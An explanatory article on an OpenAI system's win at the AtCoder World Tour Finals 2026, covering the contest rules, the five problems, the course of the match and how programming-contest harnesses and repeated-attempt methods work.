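# OpenAI's win over the human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026

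## The contest, the rules of the match and the result

On 9 July 2026, an AI system from OpenAI beat twelve of the world's strongest competitive programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The match was an exhibition within the official Algorithm Division final, where entrants had seven hours to solve five problems. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored the maximum 8,300 points. The best human, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300. These figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), which also reports that no human solved problem C or E. Those two problems were worth 4,000 points together, equal to the system's winning margin.

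### Competitive programming and the two divisions

In competitive programming, people write programs to solve problems within a time limit. Each problem statement specifies the input a program will receive, the output it must produce, and how much running time and memory it may use. Competitors submit their programs to a server, which runs them on hidden test inputs. Nobody reads the code, so its style does not affect the score.

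The best-known programming contests are the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs programming contests online all year and gives regular competitors a rating that rises and falls with their results. The year's best performers compete in person in Tokyo at its World Tour Finals, which have two divisions that test rather different skills.

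Programs in the Algorithm Division must give exact answers. A very easy task might be to count the pairs that add up to 1,000 in a list of 200,000 whole numbers. The obvious program compares every number with every other, which takes about 20 billion comparisons, too many for a time limit of a couple of seconds. A better program goes through the list once and keeps a table of how often each number has appeared. When it reaches a 300, it adds the number of earlier 700s to a running total and enters the 300 in the table. It needs only about 200,000 such steps. The obvious method is also too slow for the problems in the final, but there the best people in the world can take hours to find the fact that makes a faster method possible. The program may then be quite short. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish competitor better known as Psyho, described AtCoder's on-site Algorithm problems to his followers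 as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, The Decoder reported.

In the Heuristic Division there is one problem, and no perfect answer is within reach. The company's account on the Codeforces forum, atcoder_official (2026), in *AtCoder Heuristic Contest 064 Announcement*, described the aim of such contests as a better solution to a problem whose optimal solution is hard to find. One of the regular online rounds, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, makes a good example. Entrants planned the purchase of machines that produce apples, and of further machines that build those machines, so as to end up with as many apples as possible. Buying apple machines straight away brings in apples early but limits growth. Putting everything into machine-builders pays off only if enough time remains at the end. There are far too many possible plans to check them all, so competitors write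 programs that search for good ones, and whoever finds the better plans wins. (Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, won that round with an AI agent in a field of more than 800.)

According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, entrants in the 2026 Heuristic final worked over two days and could resubmit as often as they liked, with at least five minutes between submissions. Submissions closed overnight, from 22:00 to 08:00. The ranking shown during the contest was provisional. Afterwards, AtCoder ran each entrant's last working submission on fresh inputs, so a program tuned too closely to the provisional tests would drop in the ranking. The Heuristic Division scores programs by how well they perform, whereas a program in the Algorithm Division earns points only if it solves the problem, and an entrant who has solved every problem cannot score higher.

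### How the finalists qualified

AtCoder invited twelve people to each division based on their 2025 results. For the Algorithm Division, it counted only the AtCoder Grand Contests, the hardest of its regular online rounds. The top thirty in each contest received points, called GP30: 100 for first place, 75 for second, 60 for third, 50 for fourth, 45 for fifth, and so on down to 1 for thirtieth. Competitors who tied each received the average of the points for the places they shared. If someone missed a contest because they had helped write its problems, AtCoder scaled up their total in proportion. The twelve people with the highest totals were invited, with flights and hotel paid. Finalists had to compete on site, and if one could not come, the place went to the next in line.

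The Heuristic Division used the same table for its own series of contests, except that short contests counted half as much as long ones.

This scale favors a few very strong results over consistent results throughout the year. A single win earned 100 points, and one of the twelve who competed in Tokyo had qualified with a total of 98. The finalists are listed below with their ratings and qualifying scores from AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists*.

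| Finalist | Country as listed | Rating | GP30 score | GP30 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tourist | Belarus | 3797 | 277 | 1 |
| ksun48 | Canada | 3670 | 266 | 2 |
| liuhengxi | China | 3285 | 205 | 3 |
| Kevin090228 | China | 3019 | 185 | 4 |
| ecnerwala | United States | 3619 | 173 | 6 |
| jiangly | China | 3607 | 129 | 7 |
| tour1st | China | 3381 | 114 | 8 |
| turmax | Other | 3370 | 114 | 8 |
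| noimi | Japan | 3177 | 114 | 8 |
| gblaasnicse | China | 3162 | 107 | 11 |
| Nachia | Japan | 3239 | 98 | 13 |
| peti1234 | Hungary | 3235 | 89 | 14 |

The runner-up to OpenAI's system, tour1st (with the digit 1 in place of the letter i), is a different person from tourist, the top qualifier. The top qualifier is Gennady Korotkevich of Belarus, the highest-rated player in the field and probably the most famous competitive programmer alive. The runner-up is from China and has a rating some 400 points lower. In AtCoder's questionnaire for finalists, tour1st named Korotkevich as a competitor to respect and gave "Reach Top 11" as the goal for the event.

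Other answers give an idea of how hard these finals are. Kevin090228, who had qualified fourth, hoped to get at least one problem accepted, and peti1234, who had finished fifth in an earlier edition, hoped for a positive score. They were partly joking, but with five problems and no partial credit, even a finalist could realistically score zero. As for the machine, ecnerwala, who had won the 2024 final, wrote "Win it all!", while ksun48 wrote "Lose gracefully to LLMs", meaning large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

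The finalists were not quite the top twelve qualifiers. The qualifying ranks skip from 4 to 6 and from 11 to 13, so two people who had earned a place did not play, and Nachia and peti1234 came in as the next in line. AtCoder's list of finalists omits the absentees' names. Judging by the scores on either side, the fifth-place qualifier had between 173 and 185 GP30 points, close to ecnerwala's total, and was probably a serious contender. The other absentee had earned the last qualifying place.

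Ratings show a wider gap between the field and the world's elite. Six of the top eleven players in AtCoder's world ranking of April 2026 were in the final, including ecnerwala, who ranked fifth, and Korotkevich and ksun48, who both ranked higher. The five absent players were the other two in the top four, along with mulgokizary, Radewoosh and Um_nik, who ranked eighth, ninth and eleventh. Some of these five may have been the missing qualifiers; the rest had not collected enough points in the qualifying contests in 2025. Kevin090228 had the lowest rating in the field but the fourth-best qualifying record.

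The finalists were therefore twelve of the best programmers in the world, rather than the twelve best. The missing players probably wouldn't have changed the result. OpenAI's system took every available point, so any of them would have had to solve all five problems just to tie, and no human finalist solved more than three.

The Heuristic field also had a gap, with its first-ranked qualifier missing. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* lists the twelve qualifiers ranked 2 to 13, eleven from Japan and one from Georgia. Dębiak, who won that division in 2025, is not listed either.

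### Points, penalties and prizes

The five problems of the Algorithm final carried fixed values, which AtCoder published on the official contest page, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*:

| Problem | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 900 | 900 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 8,300 |

An entrant who solved a problem received its full value. The contest ran with full feedback, meaning that AtCoder judged each submission during the contest and immediately told the entrant whether it had passed. Entrants in Tokyo could therefore start fixing a failed program right away. Some other competitions withhold the verdict until the end, so competitors may not learn that a solution failed until it is too late to fix it.

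The time limit was 420 minutes, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, the page for a parallel online round that let the public try the final without a place in the official standings. Press accounts also describe a seven-hour match. The AtCoder page credits the problems to maroonrk, who also wrote the 2025 final. That final lasted 300 minutes, and its five problems were worth 800, 1,000, 1,400, 1,400 and 2,000 points, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm*. Problems D and E in 2026 were each worth more than any problem in 2025, and the extra two hours suggest that AtCoder expected the 2026 set to take longer.

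The last two problems, D and E, were worth 5,000 of the 8,300 points, about 60 per cent. Someone who solved A, B and C would have 3,300 points and would rank below someone who solved only A and D, with 3,400. No human solved C or E, so tour1st must have solved A, B and D to reach 4,300. If OpenAI's system had solved only A, B and C, it would have finished 1,000 points behind tour1st.

AtCoder ranked entrants by total points and used penalties only to break ties. An entrant's penalty was the time of their last submission that added points, plus five minutes for each incorrect submission. The ICPC, by contrast, adds up the separate times for each problem.

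Three imaginary entrants show how points and penalties determine rank. Aiko solves A, B and C, finishing at minute 300 with eight wrong submissions, so she has 3,300 points and a penalty of 300 + 8 × 5 = 340 minutes. Ben solves only A and B, finishing by minute 90 with no wrong submissions, so he has 1,800 points and a penalty of 90 minutes. Aiko ranks above Ben because she has more points, and penalties only break ties. Chen also solves A, B and C, finishing at minute 320 with one wrong submission, for a penalty of 325 minutes. Chen and Aiko are tied on points, so Chen's lower penalty puts him ahead, even though he finished twenty minutes later.

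A wrong submission can therefore lower an entrant's rank only if another entrant finishes with exactly the same score. OpenAI's system won by 4,000 points, so it would still have won if it had submitted a hundred wrong programs and added 500 minutes to its penalty. The same rule applied to the humans. Because the verdict also comes back immediately, any entrant risks little by submitting a program that may be wrong.

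The prizes were 1,000,000 yen for first place, 300,000 for second and 100,000 for third. The first prize was double that of 2025. AtCoder also offered a Humanity Prevails Award of 600,000 yen in each division to a participant who both defeated the AI and took first place, which would have brought the winner's total to 1.6 million yen. As the match turned out, winning the award in the Algorithm Division would have required solving all five problems with a lower penalty than the AI's.

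OpenAI sponsored the finals, as it had in 2025, and also competed in them. AtCoder ran the contest and published the scoring in advance. The contest page does not describe the AI's working conditions, such as how much computing power it could use.

### The dates and the awards ceremony

OpenAI had an entrant in both the Heuristic and Algorithm finals and won both. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), published the week of the event, reports that the two-day Heuristic contest ended on Wednesday night and the Algorithm contest followed the next day. The Heuristic final was therefore on 7 and 8 July and the Algorithm final on 9 July.

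In 2025 OpenAI had competed only in the Heuristic Division because, according to Understanding AI, its models were not yet good enough for the other division. Dębiak beat it and posted that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)". The name of the 2026 award echoes his post. No human in either division met the conditions for that award, and at the ceremony the organisers instead gave OpenAI a "humanity surrenders" award for each division.

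## The five problems and how the match unfolded

The match was harder for OpenAI's system than the final score suggests. It solved three of the five problems in about an hour, then went roughly two hours without solving another, and a human would have won if it had solved no more.

### How hard the problems were

Accounts of the match identify the problems only by letter, from A to E. The best guide to their difficulty is the points AtCoder assigned to each one in advance, since organisers give more points to problems they expect fewer people to solve. The table compares the 2026 final with the 2025 final and two of AtCoder's regular online rounds from November 2026, one for beginners and one Grand Contest.

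| Contest | Minutes | Points per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner Contest 483 | 100 | 100, 200, 300, 400, 450, 500, 575 |
| Grand Contest 079 | 210 | 700, 1,100, 1,100, 1,900 |
| 2025 Algorithm final | 300 | 800, 1,000, 1,400, 1,400, 2,000 |
| 2026 Algorithm final | 420 | 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500, 2,500 |

The beginner round's seven problems add up to 2,525 points, about as much as problem D alone. A and B, the lowest-scoring problems in the final, were each worth far more than the hardest beginner problem. maroonrk wrote both finals and the Grand Contest, so the point values in the last three rows are probably fairly comparable. On that scale, D and E are worth far more than any other problem.

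AtCoder set the point values before the match as a forecast of difficulty, and people who followed the match agreed with them. Dębiak, the 2025 Heuristic winner, called D and E unusually hard even for AtCoder, according to The Decoder. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said as a guest on the livestream that the two problems were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen before. An OpenAI employee has some reason to exaggerate the difficulty of problems that OpenAI's system is struggling with, but the point values support his assessment.

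In a November 2026 post on AtCoder's site, maroonrk, who wrote the problems, said that seeing AI solve every problem was "a shock", despite having expected for some time that AI would one day beat the finalists.

### What such a problem demands

In an easy contest problem, the statement more or less contains the method. One problem from AtCoder Beginner Contest 260 gives two exam scores for each of up to 1,000 candidates and asks which candidates a school will admit. The school fills its places in three stages, each with its own way of ranking the candidates. *AtCoder Beginner Contest 260 A~F Solutions*, by goodcoder666, explains that a program can sort the candidates three times. The competitor only needs to turn the rules into code without making a mistake.

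Harder problems state a goal but leave competitors to find the method. Competitors call a fact that makes a fast program possible an "observation". Before the final, tour1st told AtCoder that problems needing interesting observations were a favourite type.

"Edit Distance Parity", the opening problem in the final of a 2026 tournament at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a good small example. It is much easier than the AtCoder problems in Tokyo, but readers can check its main observation on paper. The explanation below builds on the organisers' published solution (MITIT, 2026).

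The edit distance between two words is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into the other. Each change inserts, deletes or replaces one letter. CAT becomes ACT in two changes: delete the C, then insert it again after the A. To compute such a distance, programs usually fill in a table of distances between the beginnings of the two words:

| | (nothing) | A | AC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
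| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **CA** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **CAT** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The top row and left column are easy, because turning nothing into a three-letter word takes three insertions. For every other cell, if the last letters of the row and column labels match, the value is the number diagonally up and to the left. If they differ, the value is one more than the smallest of the three neighbouring numbers (above, left and diagonal). The answer, 2, is in the bottom right corner.

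Now suppose that someone erases the words and the numbers, and leaves only a note in each cell of whether its number was odd or even. The nine inner cells become:

- odd, odd, even
- odd, even, even
- even, even, even

The task is to recover the distances.

The obvious program tries every possible pair of three-letter words, builds the table for each pair, and stops when the odd-even pattern matches. With 26 letters there are about 309 million pairs, which is slow but possible. For two ten-letter words there are about 2 × 10²⁸ pairs, too many for any computer to try.

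The problem is solvable because each number in the table either equals its diagonal neighbour or exceeds it by one. It can't exceed it by more, because once one of the shorter beginnings has been turned into the other, at most one replacement handles the two extra letters. It can't be smaller either. Adding a letter to a word changes its distance from another word by at most one, so the number above and the number to the left are each at least the diagonal number minus one. When the letters differ, the rule adds one to the smallest neighbour, so the result is at least the diagonal number. If the letters match, the two numbers are equal.

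So each cell has only two candidates, consecutive whole numbers, and the note in the cell shows whether the odd or the even one is correct. The top left inner cell has a diagonal neighbour of 0, so it holds 0 or 1, and its note is odd, so it holds 1. The next cell to the right has a diagonal neighbour of 1, which leaves 1 or 2, and odd means 1. The third has a diagonal neighbour of 2, which leaves 2 or 3, and even means 2. The first inner row is therefore 1, 1, 2. The same steps give 1, 2, 2 for the second row and 2, 2, 2 for the third, which matches the original table. Filling in this table takes nine steps, and a table for ten-letter words takes a hundred.

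The recovered numbers also show which letters were the same. In the first inner row, the second cell and its diagonal neighbour both hold 1. If the letters had differed, the rule would have produced 2, because the smallest neighbour is 1. So the first letter of one word must equal the second letter of the other. The remaining cells show in the same way that the words have three different letters, in the order XYZ and YXZ. CAT and ACT fit this pattern, and so do DOG and ODG, which have the same table.

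A program for recovering the distances needs only two short loops, and the hard part is seeing that it should check the diagonal neighbour. Ideas of this kind can be reused in other problems. In the solutions that ICPC (2026) published for its Asia Pacific Championship, one two-player game depends on a count that changes by at most one per move, so a player whose count is below zero can't get above it in a single turn. Experienced competitors know many such ideas, so a problem worth 2,500 points presumably requires them to combine several or find one that none of them has used before.

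Korotkevich, the top qualifier, told AtCoder that the most challenging problem he had ever solved was "Adjacent Xor Game" from the 2022 World Tour Finals, and that his aim for 2026 was to update that answer.

### The match by the clock

OpenAI's system solved A, B and C in about an hour, which gave it 3,300 points. Minaiev said that in OpenAI's tests on earlier competitions, the system typically solved every problem in under an hour. It may have seen solutions to those older problems in training, since they are widely available online. But A, B and C were new and the system solved them about as fast, so memory of old solutions can't explain much of its speed.

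The system then got stuck on D and E. Two hours into the match, it had solved neither despite multiple attempts, according to The Decoder, which drew on Dębiak's running commentary on X. None of the humans had solved more than one problem by then, so the best possible human score was 2,500, if somebody had started with D, and the system was ahead of everyone.

Its lead was not safe, however, since it still needed D or E to finish ahead of tour1st.

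OpenAI's system solved D after about three hours, bringing its score to 5,800 points. That turned out to be enough to win, since no human finalist reached that score in the roughly four hours that remained. Nobody could have known this at the time, because a finalist who solved A, B, D and E would have had 6,800 points and overtaken the system if it had not solved E.

OpenAI's system solved the last problem, E, shortly after Minaiev had left the livestream. Solving it raised the margin of victory from 1,500 points to 4,000. On air, Minaiev had called the result pretty unexpected. He had come to Tokyo expecting the system to solve every problem, and then saw how hard D and E were.

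Dębiak concluded from problem D that AI had moved past a stage in which it tended either to find the right solution quickly or to be helpless. If a system that has failed for an hour never recovers, human rivals can use more time to catch up, but in Tokyo the extra time helped the AI as well.

A system that succeeds late may have learned from its failed attempts and got closer with each one, or it may have made many unrelated attempts, each with a small chance of success, until one worked. The timing alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 63 per cent of the time, and at least one of three hundred about 95 per cent. Dębiak's remark holds in both cases, because a helpless system would have no chance however many times it tried. But only a system that learns from its failed attempts is doing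 something like what a person does in the third hour of a hard problem.

Later work on a different model shows how much retrying can contribute. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, tested a small model on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. After training for the purpose, the model scored 291 points. With a procedure that generates varied solutions, evaluates them and refines them in further rounds, it scored 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. The model itself was unchanged, so a late success can owe a lot to the software around a model. However, the procedure mixes fresh attempts with improvements to old ones, so the two scores don't show which helped more.

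Dębiak was probably right about the direction of change, but late successes were also not entirely new in July 2026. At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved the hardest of the twelve problems on its ninth submission.

### The finalists' scores

The 4,300 points that tour1st earned from A, B and D (900 + 900 + 2,500) were the most that any human could have scored without C or E. It follows that tour1st solved every problem that any of the twelve solved. If the finalists had formed a single team and pooled all their correct programs, the team would also have scored 4,300 and lost by the same 4,000 points. (A real team would have shared ideas too, and might have done better.)

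Every finalist's total must therefore be one of six numbers: 0, 900, 1,800, 2,500, 3,400 or 4,300. Since there were twelve finalists, some must have tied on points, and AtCoder would have separated them by their penalties.

Nobody solved C or E, so of the three problems worth the most points, only D could have given Korotkevich the new hardest problem he had hoped for.

### Why nobody solved C

D and E were the hardest problems by points and by reputation, but no human finalist solved C or E. At least one solved D, which was worth 2,500 points, compared with 1,500 for C.

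| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved in about an hour or less | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved in about an hour or less | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved in about an hour or less | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Not solved |

The system progressed through the problems in line with maroonrk's point values, starting with the lower-scoring ones and then moving to the two high-scoring ones, while the human finalists' results did not follow those values. One might have expected the reverse, since maroonrk is a human setting problems for humans.

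The simplest explanation is that C was harder for people than its author thought. Setters already know the solution when they assign the points, so it is difficult for them to judge how long others will need to find it. An AI system might have found C easier if the problem called for a well-documented but obscure technique, or for trying a long list of standard ideas until one fitted. A model trained on nearly everything written on the subject, and which doesn't get tired, would be good at both. This is speculation, but it would account for the gap without assuming that the system reasons better than people in general.

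Another explanation is tactical. A finalist who had solved A and B and expected to finish only one more problem had to choose between C and D. D was worth 2,500 points and C 1,500, so C was the better choice only if the finalist's chance of solving it was at least two thirds higher than their chance of solving D. Several strong competitors may have picked D, and any who failed to solve it would have ended with neither. OpenAI's system did not face this choice in the same way, since software can run many copies of a model and assign some to each problem.

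The 2025 ICPC World Finals in Baku show how a problem can go unsolved for lack of time. None of the top three teams solved problem C (unrelated to the AtCoder problem with the same letter), according to the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025). The winners, from St. Petersburg State University, solved the other eleven problems, finishing the last of them in minute 298 of a 300-minute contest, and never submitted a program for C. The University of Tokyo, in second place, didn't submit one either, and Beijing Jiaotong University, in third, made one failed attempt. OpenAI's entrant solved all twelve problems; GPT-5 solved eleven and the experimental model solved the hardest (Willison, 2025). The scoreboard therefore doesn't show whether the St. Petersburg team could have solved C with another hour.

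Twelve people are also a small sample. If each finalist had a 10 per cent chance of solving C, independently of the others, all twelve would fail about 28 per cent of the time. With a 20 per cent chance each, they would all fail about 7 per cent of the time. So one or two of them might have solved C on a better day. The same is true of E, where the high point value makes a low chance of solving it more believable.

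The humans' failed submissions would help to choose between these explanations. Many wrong programs for C would suggest that people tried it and found it too hard, while very few would suggest that they spent their time on D instead. I suspect it was some of both, but even if the reason was tactical, the system had a large advantage on C. It solved three problems, including C, in about an hour, while no human had solved a second problem after two hours.

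The gap between the system and the human finalists was much smaller on D. The system solved it in about three hours, after some failed attempts, and tour1st solved it within the seven hours while also solving A and B.

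## How OpenAI's system worked

Borys Minaiev gave the main public account of OpenAI's system during the livestream. According to The Decoder, he described it as a model with a small harness to scale compute at test time. A harness is software that runs a model, usually many times, tests the resulting programs and decides which to submit. Test-time compute is the computing used to solve a problem, rather than to train the model. A harness lets a system use far more computing on a problem like D than a single run of the model would.

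### What OpenAI disclosed

Minaiev said the model was "comparable" to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, so the model used in Tokyo may not have been exactly the one that customers got. The system had no internet access during the match, but it could use what the model had learned in training.

Minaiev also said that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems. By his estimate, then, a system from January 2026 would have solved at most two of the five. If those two were A and B, it would have scored 1,800 points and finished 2,500 points behind tour1st. This was a remark on a livestream and not a measured result, but Minaiev was in a good position to judge.

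The harness was a change from the ICPC World Finals of September 2025. Willison quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI as saying that the system there chose its own submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". Its first answer was correct on eleven of the twelve problems, which left little room for a harness to improve the result. There was more room at the AtCoder final, where OpenAI's system repeatedly failed two problems.

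OpenAI does not seem to have published a fuller description since the match. It has not said how many attempts the system made in parallel, how many chips it ran on or what the seven hours cost. It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained the model for programming contests. The Decoder reports that the company stressed it had not trained its 2025 entrants for the particular competitions they entered. In his reported remarks about Tokyo, Minaiev did not say whether the same was true there. AtCoder's contest page describes the entrant only as an AI agent from OpenAI.

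The cost of running such systems can vary widely. Sakana AI said its winning run in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 cost about $1,300 in total. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a system described later in this section used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at once. OpenAI's system could have cost about as much as either of these, or far more or less, which matters for the dispute over whether the match was fair.

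### What a harness can add

OpenAI sells two ways to use more computing power on a problem. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*, a "max" setting gives the model more time on a task, and an "ultra" mode starts several subagents that work in parallel. OpenAI hasn't said whether the system in Tokyo used either of them or something built for the occasion.

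Even a small harness can make a large difference. Later in July, OpenAI tested Sol, the most advanced version of GPT-5.6, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that a system has to figure out by playing. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the game's record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI wrote a harness that kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced only about a sixth as much output, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with the new harness,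 when no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

A system that works on one contest problem for three hours, like one that plays puzzle games, needs some way to keep track of what it has already tried. But programming contests differ from puzzle games, and OpenAI's system in Tokyo may not have used any equivalent of these particular fixes.

### From many programs to one submission

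Other teams have published enough to show how a contest system can work. The general method is below, but OpenAI has not confirmed that its own system used it.

In the earlier example of counting the pairs that add up to 1,000 in a list of numbers, the harness first has the model write many programs, perhaps a hundred, and discards any that don't run. It also has the model write the slow program that compares every number with every other. That program is too slow to submit, but it is so simple that it is almost certainly right, and it needs only 45 comparisons for a list of ten numbers.

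Next, the harness generates thousands of short random lists and runs the fast and slow programs on all of them. Suppose one of the fast programs mistakenly enters each number in its table before looking for a partner, instead of afterwards. Given the list 300, 500, 700, it correctly pairs 300 with 700, but it also pairs 500 with itself, so it answers 2 while the slow program answers 1. This mistake shows up only in lists that contain a 500. If each list has ten random numbers between 1 and 1,000, about one list in a hundred contains a 500, so a thousand lists will almost certainly expose the mistake. The harness can then give the model the failing list and ask for a corrected program.

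Short lists don't expose every mistake, however. Another program might keep its running total in a type of variable that can't hold numbers above about 2.1 billion. Ten numbers never form more than 45 pairs, so this program passes every short test. It gives the wrong answer for a list with 200,000 copies of 500, which contains about 20 billion pairs. The slow program would take too long on such a list, but the harness can run several fast programs on it and compare their answers. If two of them disagree, at least one is wrong.

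Finally, the harness chooses a program to submit. The penalty for a wrong submission in Tokyo was small, so the system could also test programs by submitting them to AtCoder's server.

On harder problems, slow programs can also help find the idea behind a solution. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) describes a system that begins by guessing facts about the problem, such as a formula for the answer. It then solves many small cases by brute force and compares the results with the formula. If a case contradicts the formula, the model gets the counterexample and proposes a new formula. Guesses that pass these checks go to the main model as hints. In the edit distance problem, a system like this could find from small tables that each number equals its diagonal neighbour or exceeds it by one, without proving it first.

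GrandCode's team also used 50 problems from Codeforces, a large contest site, to check whether programs that passed the system's own tests would pass the official ones. With a basic set of tests, programs for 42 of the 50 problems did. The number rose to 48 when the team added inputs designed to expose mistakes, including ones on which two candidate programs gave different answers. For the last two, the system needed verdicts from the Codeforces server, which it used to write further tests. Even good private tests can therefore miss mistakes, so immediate verdicts like those in Tokyo are useful.

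GrandCode finished first in three live Codeforces rounds in March 2026, ahead of every human participant. Two were aimed at lower-rated competitors, and the third was for all levels.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 2 per cent and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

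| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So a system can usually solve a problem even when its model fails on nearly every attempt. In practice, though, the chances are lower than the table shows, because a model's attempts tend to go wrong in the same way. If the model misses the key idea once, it will probably miss it again.

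A model's average success rate doesn't show how many problems it will solve with repeated attempts. If a model has a 2 per cent chance per attempt on every problem in a large set, a hundred attempts at each will solve about 87 per cent of them. If it instead has a 20 per cent chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the rest, its average is still 2 per cent, but a hundred attempts at each will solve only 10 per cent of them. Because the chance can vary this much between problems, a long run of failures on a new problem is evidence that the chance of success is very low and that more of the same attempts won't help.

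Li and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts helped the part of GrandCode that guesses facts. Its first guess was correct on 52 per cent of 200 problems. If every guess had independently had a 52 per cent chance of being correct on every problem, five guesses would have included a correct one about 97 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 57 per cent, so on most of these problems the model was either right on its first guess or wrong on all five.

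The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but the system still has to recognise a correct program. With p = 2 per cent, 200 attempts include four correct programs on average, and at least one 98 per cent of the time. If exactly four are correct and the system submits ten of the 200 at random, the chance that those ten include a correct one is only about 19 per cent.

One way to choose better submissions is to group programs by what they do. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026) presents GenCluster, which generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups and submits programs from each in turn. This avoids using several submissions on versions of the same idea. With GenCluster, gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in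 Informatics. Grouping can still lead to a wrong choice, since the programs in the largest group may all make the same mistake.

### A published system that outscored the best human

Ginsburg and four co-authors have published a much more detailed account of a contest system than OpenAI has. They used two of Nvidia's Nemotron models. The smaller has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and uses 3 billion at a time. The larger has 550 billion and uses 55 billion at a time.

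The team collected 22,000 problems, each with tests and known solutions, from two decades of contests and from online platforms. They removed any problems they planned to use for evaluation. Another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then wrote 1.2 million solutions, including the reasoning, and the team trained the smaller model to imitate them. In some of these examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved a flawed solution, so that the smaller model would learn to revise solutions as well as write them from scratch.

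The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote programs itself. It received a reward of 1 for a program with full marks and 0 for any other. It made 16 attempts at each problem and learned from the problem only if some attempts succeeded and others failed, so very easy and very hard problems were of little use.

The smaller model's scores on the 2025 olympiad problems, out of a maximum of 600, show what each stage added.

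| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt per problem | 130 |
| After training on worked solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| With repeated attempts and feedback | 468 |

The last row comes from a procedure called GenCorrect. For each problem, the model writes up to 200 programs. The software discards those that don't compile, picks ten whose text differs as much as possible, submits them and records the scores. In the next round, the software gives the model the problem again, along with a few of the earlier programs, their scores and the parts of the problem that remain unsolved. The model may build on the earlier programs or ignore them. Five rounds use all 50 submissions that the olympiad allows for each problem.

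The smaller model averaged 361 points after the first round and gained another 107 over the next four. The larger model started a little lower, at 344, but finished at 502, so it gained more from seeing its earlier results.

The olympiad's scoring makes this kind of revision easier because it divides each problem into subtasks, some with smaller or simpler inputs, and gives points for each. A partial score, such as 40 out of 100, shows what already works in a program. The ICPC gives no partial credit, and GenCorrect helped much less there. On the 2025 World Finals problems, the larger model averaged 9.0 out of 12 after one round and 9.6 after two, with no further improvement in the next three rounds. The Algorithm final in Tokyo also gave no partial credit. When OpenAI's system failed on problem D, the verdict would have given little indication of how close it was, so the system probably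 needed good tests of its own, a large supply of new ideas, or both.

Ginsburg's team then ran the larger model live during the 2026 olympiad, before the problems became public. The system competed unofficially, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12.

For the live run, the team accepted slightly worse programs in order to get many more of them. They stored the model's parameters less precisely and adjusted how it generated text. This made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score from a single attempt on the 2025 problems from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent of the maximum. In the last round, they raised the number of programs for each problem from 200 to 1,000. To choose among them, the team had the model write a scoring script and programs that generated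 test inputs. They then ran every candidate on 100 of these inputs and submitted the ten that ranked highest under the script.

Luck also played a part. After the olympiad, the team ran the ordinary version of GenCorrect on the same problems five times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. The worst of these runs would have finished just behind the best human. The live results at the olympiad and in Tokyo were each one of a range of possible results.

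### How much the model itself contributed

Training and repeated attempts both improved the Nemotron system's results. Training added 161 points to the smaller model's score on the 2025 problems, and GenCorrect added another 177. Even with 200 attempts at the problems, the original, untrained version scored only 272, less than the trained version scored with one attempt. To get the 272, the team counted the best result on every subtask, as if the best program had always been submitted.

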